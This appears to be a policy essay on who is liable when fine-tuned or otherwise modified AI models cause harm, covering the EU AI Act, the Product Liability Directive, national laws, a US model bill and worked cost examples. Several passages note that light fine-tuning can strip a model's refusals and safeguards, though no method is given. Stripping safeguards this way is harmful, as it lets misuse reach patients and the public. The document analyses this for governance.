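If someone who modifies a model does not know how much computing power the developer used, they can compare their own use with a third of a fixed figure. The fixed figure is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

If Birch trains its model on 10,000 notes of 2,000 tokens each and makes three passes through them, it processes 60 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Even if all 816 billion of Muse Spark Open's weights were active for every token, the training would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold for systemic-risk models is about 11,000 times higher, and the lower threshold is about 110 times higher. The Commission confirms in its *General FAQ* that it expects adapters to become providers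 only in exceptional circumstances.

The most likely exceptions are firms that do a lot of reinforcement learning. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 40% of the computing power for its o1 model on training after the initial stage. A firm that did the same proportion of training on another developer's base model would use two-thirds as much computing power as that developer did, which is twice the threshold.

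An adapter that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own modification. If the model carries systemic risk, the adapter takes on all the duties that apply to such models, including notifying the Commission.

The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act, in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real.

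### Adding risk to the test

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is, because a tiny amount of tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. If the computing threshold were the only test, a firm could tune a powerful model on hate speech without becoming a provider. The original developer would not have made the change, so nobody would have a duty under the Act to assess the modified model.

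Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold and add a check on risk. Someone who modifies a model would become a provider if they used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, or if a structured risk review found a major new risk. In their examples, the outcome depends mostly on the data. A firm that tunes a model on well-chosen industrial records would normally pass the risk check, while one that uses hateful or heavily biased material would not. The test also covers changes that leave the weights alone. A tool that looks up answers in an ordinary company archive wouldn't make its owner a provider, but one that searches the files of a nuclear oversight agency might.

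A weakness of this approach is that adapters would review their own work. A firm can easily say where its data came from and what its product is for, but it may not notice that harmless data has weakened the model's refusals. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that full testing would be a heavy burden for small firms, but their lighter review would catch reckless adapters more reliably than those who weaken a model's refusals by accident.

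### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely.

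The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so shoppers misled by the marketing firm's fake reviews couldn't claim under it.

The table shows how the main rules apply to a modified model.

| Issue | Rule | Hosted model | Published weights |
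|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A maker has control if it modifies the product, consents to someone else's modification or can supply updates | The developer has control | Open to argument |
| Defects that arise after release | The maker escapes liability unless the cause was within its control, such as an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification | The developer rarely escapes | The developer often escapes |
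| Substantial modification | Anyone who makes one outside the maker's control, then supplies the product, counts as its manufacturer | Rarely applies, since the provider does the tuning | Can make the adapter liable |
| Free software | Exempt if developed or supplied outside a commercial activity | Doesn't apply to a paid service | Depends on why the developer published it |

Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. Where it sets no test, a modification is substantial only if it goes beyond what the maker foresaw in its original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

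The definition of control covers modifications that the maker consents to, and most licences for open-weight models permit modification. On a literal reading, Meta would therefore remain responsible for defects that Birch introduced. Hacker and Holweg instead expect anyone who substantially modifies a model to become its manufacturer. Courts may well agree with them and decide that a general licence isn't consent to any particular change. Under the directive's preamble, a maker similarly doesn't consent to an add-on merely by making it technically possible or by not forbidding it.

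Meta can publish a corrected model but can't install it on Birch's machines. A maker isn't liable when an owner fails to install a safety update, so Meta would have a good defence if it had offered the corrected model. A host can't use this defence, because it can replace a faulty model for all its users.

Software that a firm supplies free as part of its business still counts as commercial, so a developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service would probably be covered. A hobbyist who uploads a tuned model would probably be exempt. If a company then built the hobbyist's model into a product, the company, not the hobbyist, would be liable for its defects.

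Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the directive to share one definition of substantial modification, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. A shared definition would be simpler for firms, but it would make the choice of test more important. If only the one-third threshold counted, almost no firm that modified a model would become its manufacturer. The original developer could argue that the defect arose after release, and an injured person might be unable to recover damages from either firm. Adding the risk test would close most of this gap.

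### National laws and unfinished reforms

The rules on control and updates still stood in early December 2026, when the law firm Matheson described them in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). But each country must write the directive into its own law, and some were late. Ireland hadn't published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline.

Germany published its new product liability law on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order firms that are not party to a lawsuit to disclose evidence. A patient suing Birch might therefore get documents from Meta, although Meta could withhold its trade secrets.

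Products that reached the market before 9 December stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Muse Spark Open came out in October, so Meta's original release may fall under the old rules, while a version that Birch substantially modifies next year may fall under the new ones.

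The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI under national laws. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is expected only in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

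### Whom to regulate

Compensation comes after an injury, so governments may also want rules that prevent dangerous modifications. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three approaches for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group:

- **Duties on adapters:** a government could make them test modified models for dangerous abilities and report incidents. But adapters are numerous, vary widely and may know too little about the original model to find its risks.
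- **Duties on developers:** a government could require safeguards and limits on how others may modify a model. This involves fewer firms, but developers can't predict every change and might forbid too many.
- **Existing law and guidance:** a government could clarify how tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, applies to adapters, and publish voluntary advice. This is the lightest option and may be too weak.

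They expect duties on developers to be necessary, and would also place duties on adapters that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They would publish voluntary guidance for both groups.

Duties on developers would work differently for hosted and open-weight models. OpenAI already tests the models its customers tune, so a rule could set a standard for those tests. For open weights, the same duty would have to apply before release, when the developer could filter the training data, test what retraining would produce, or decide not to publish. Duties on those who adapt models could be enforced against Birch, which can be identified, but not against an anonymous uploader.

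### A model bill for American states

The United States has no federal AI liability statute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft law for state legislatures to adopt. It would treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

A developer could avoid that role by proving that someone else had made a "substantial alteration". It would have to show that:

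1. the change materially altered the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk;
2. the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen this when it released or last updated the model; and
3. the change was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm.

The defence that someone else modified the model wouldn't cover routine fine-tuning, or any modification that the developer should have known its release would make possible. Every developer of an open-weight model knows that people can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so the defence would rarely protect these developers from claims over that kind of change.

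The developer still wouldn't be liable for every harmful modification, because the claimant would have to show that the model was defective. Courts would look at how well the safeguards resisted removal by fine-tuning and whether the developer had tested for this. An open-weight developer would struggle to show that its safeguards resisted removal, and following standard industry practice wouldn't be enough to avoid liability.

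Any developer, distributor or firm that uses a defective model could have to pay a victim in full if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. Those liable would then divide the cost among themselves. Any contract requiring Alder to cover OpenAI's liability under the law would be void.

The bill might also treat some adapters as developers. A "frontier AI developer" includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a sufficiently capable model, whatever computing power they used. Birch maintains its own copy of Muse Spark Open, so if that model is capable enough, Birch could be a manufacturer alongside Meta even though its tuning was routine. Legislators who wanted to concentrate responsibility on a few large firms would need to narrow this definition.

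### The limits of lawsuits

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that ordinary tort law will govern the most advanced AI until governments regulate it more strongly. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he favors negligence, which makes developers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, over rules that make them pay regardless. He thinks negligence takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

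He would also make some cases easier to bring. For example, if a model behaves much as a person would in committing a crime, he would let a jury hear the case without further evidence that the developer was careless.

But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate new risks or disclose them. For example, if OpenAI had found in its test of gpt-oss that a retrained copy could help someone make a weapon, and had published the weights anyway, its own report would have been the best evidence against it. A developer can avoid creating such evidence by not running the test.

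Under the EU directive, a maker can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but not merely because the maker was unaware of it. The model bill would let courts count a lack of testing against a developer and would require the developer to keep its test records for at least six years. These rules discourage developers from skipping known tests. They do much less about dangers that only the developer is in a position to discover, because nobody else knows which tests it should have run.

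Ramakrishnan also discusses insolvency. Suppose an adapter has $2 million in assets, and its product has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the adapter can lose only its $2 million, so its expected cost is $2,000 a year. A precaution that costs $50,000 a year and halves the risk would save other people about $500,000 a year but the adapter only $1,000.

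He lists open release among the situations that product liability may not cover. He concludes that governments or neutral experts need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing their risks.

### One injury in three settings

Suppose an AI note-taking tool in an EU country records ten times the correct dose of a drug, and the patient's injuries cost €200,000. Every product involved reached the market after 9 December 2026. Investigators run 10,000 recorded consultations through both the original model and the tuned version. The original makes a dangerous dosing error in 10 consultations and the tuned version in 40.

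Hacker and Holweg propose this kind of comparison for dividing liability. Under their proposal, the adapter should pay if only the tuned model makes the error, and the developer should pay if the original model makes it at a statistically significant rate. Both can be liable if tuning makes an existing fault worse. Here the original model accounts for about a quarter of the errors, so a court might eventually assign €50,000 to the developer and €150,000 to the adapter, though the amount the patient receives depends on whom they can sue.

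**Gated fine-tuning.** Alder made the note-taking tool, so it is liable for the whole loss. OpenAI supplied the model inside it and ran the training, so it would find it hard to argue that the defect arose outside its control, though it could argue that Alder's examples caused the defect. If that fails, the patient can claim the full €200,000 from either firm. For example, if Alder has only €60,000, the patient can collect the other €140,000 from OpenAI.

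A cap on OpenAI's liability in its contract with Alder wouldn't bind the patient, but it could affect how the two firms divide the compensation. If the patient recovers the full amount from Alder and the contract limits Alder's claim against OpenAI to €20,000, Alder may bear €30,000 of OpenAI's €50,000 share.

**Downloaded weights and a known adapter.** Birch also made its own tool and is liable for the whole loss. The patient can claim from Meta if a court decides that 10 errors in 10,000 made the original model defective. Meta might reply that a doctor should check a general-purpose model's output before relying on it. If the court accepts this and Birch has only €60,000, the patient cannot recover the other €140,000.

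Someone anonymously posts a tuned medical model on a download site, a clinic runs it, and a patient is harmed. The patient can't find the uploader, who is probably exempt as a hobbyist anyway. The clinic didn't make the model, so the patient would normally have to prove under national law that the clinic was careless. A claim against the original developer would face the same difficulty as the claim against Meta. If both claims fail, the patient gets nothing unless the country has a compensation fund, which the directive permits but doesn't require.

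| Setting | Who pays under the EU directive and national law | Who could pay if a US state adopted the model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Gated fine-tuning | Alder, and OpenAI if its model was defective | OpenAI and Alder |
| Downloaded weights, known adapter | Birch, and Meta if its original model was defective | Meta and Birch |
| Anonymous adapter | The clinic if it was careless; the developer if the original was defective; otherwise nobody | The original developer, and possibly the clinic |

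The last column assumes that the model is powerful enough for the bill to apply and that a court finds it defective. The bill would make the most difference when whoever adapted the model is anonymous, since the original developer might then be the only party with enough money to pay.

Deliberate misuse would be harder to bring under the directive. Suppose the anonymous adapter removes a model's safeguards, and a criminal uses the result to shut down a hospital's computers. A maker remains fully liable when a hacker exploits a defect in its product, but the patients would have to show that the model is defective because anyone can remove its safeguards. Courts consider foreseeable misuse only if it is "not unreasonable", such as a machine operator losing concentration, and retraining a model for crime hardly fits that description.

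### Does the law reward giving up control?

Under the EU directive, a developer that keeps control of its model remains responsible for updates, missing safety fixes and the modifications it allows. A developer that gives up control can more easily argue that a defect arose later. Critics could fairly object that this rewards developers for making themselves unable to prevent harm.

Suppose a hosted model would cause €10 million of harm and its developer would pay for all of it. If the developer published the weights, the harm would rise to €30 million, but the developer would pay only €4 million because most of the defects would arise in other people's copies. The developer would save €6 million by publishing, and victims who would have been fully compensated would instead bear €26 million of the losses themselves.

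A court can treat the release itself as something the developer controlled. It would then ask what a careful developer would have expected people to do with the weights, as the New York court asked what Hobart knew about its grinders. Under the model bill, which takes this approach, a developer can't use a foreseeable modification as a defence.

Lower liability probably does little to encourage developers to give up control of their most profitable models, because they would lose far more revenue by publishing the weights than they would save on liability. The incentive matters more for older and smaller models, which earn less from hosting.

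### Would wider liability end open release?

Developers can reasonably reply that they shouldn't have to pay for changes they can't prevent, made by people who pay them nothing.

Suppose publishing a small model would bring its developer €3 million in new cloud business and be worth €40 million to users, while modified copies would cause €5 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for all of that harm, it would lose €2 million by publishing, so it would keep the weights private. Society would then lose €38 million in net benefits.

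Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay nothing if it had filtered the training data sensibly, tested a retrained copy and reasonably concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. It would then publish the model, and victims of the €5 million of harm would have to seek compensation from the people who adapted it or from a public fund. If the same model could help people cause €500 million of harm, a court should find that a careful developer wouldn't have published it. Negligence therefore seems better suited to open release than a rule that makes the developer pay for all the harm.

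A developer still needs some idea, before publishing a model, of what a court will consider careful. The guidance that Williams and colleagues recommend could provide this by describing the retraining tests expected for each level of capability. Courts could also limit damages to the harm that the release added, since criminals might have done some of the total harm anyway with a rival's model.

Even a well-designed negligence rule has little effect when the possible harm far exceeds the developer's assets. If a model could contribute to a disaster on that scale, a regulator would have to decide before release whether the developer may publish the weights, because no court could make the developer pay for the damage or recall the copies.
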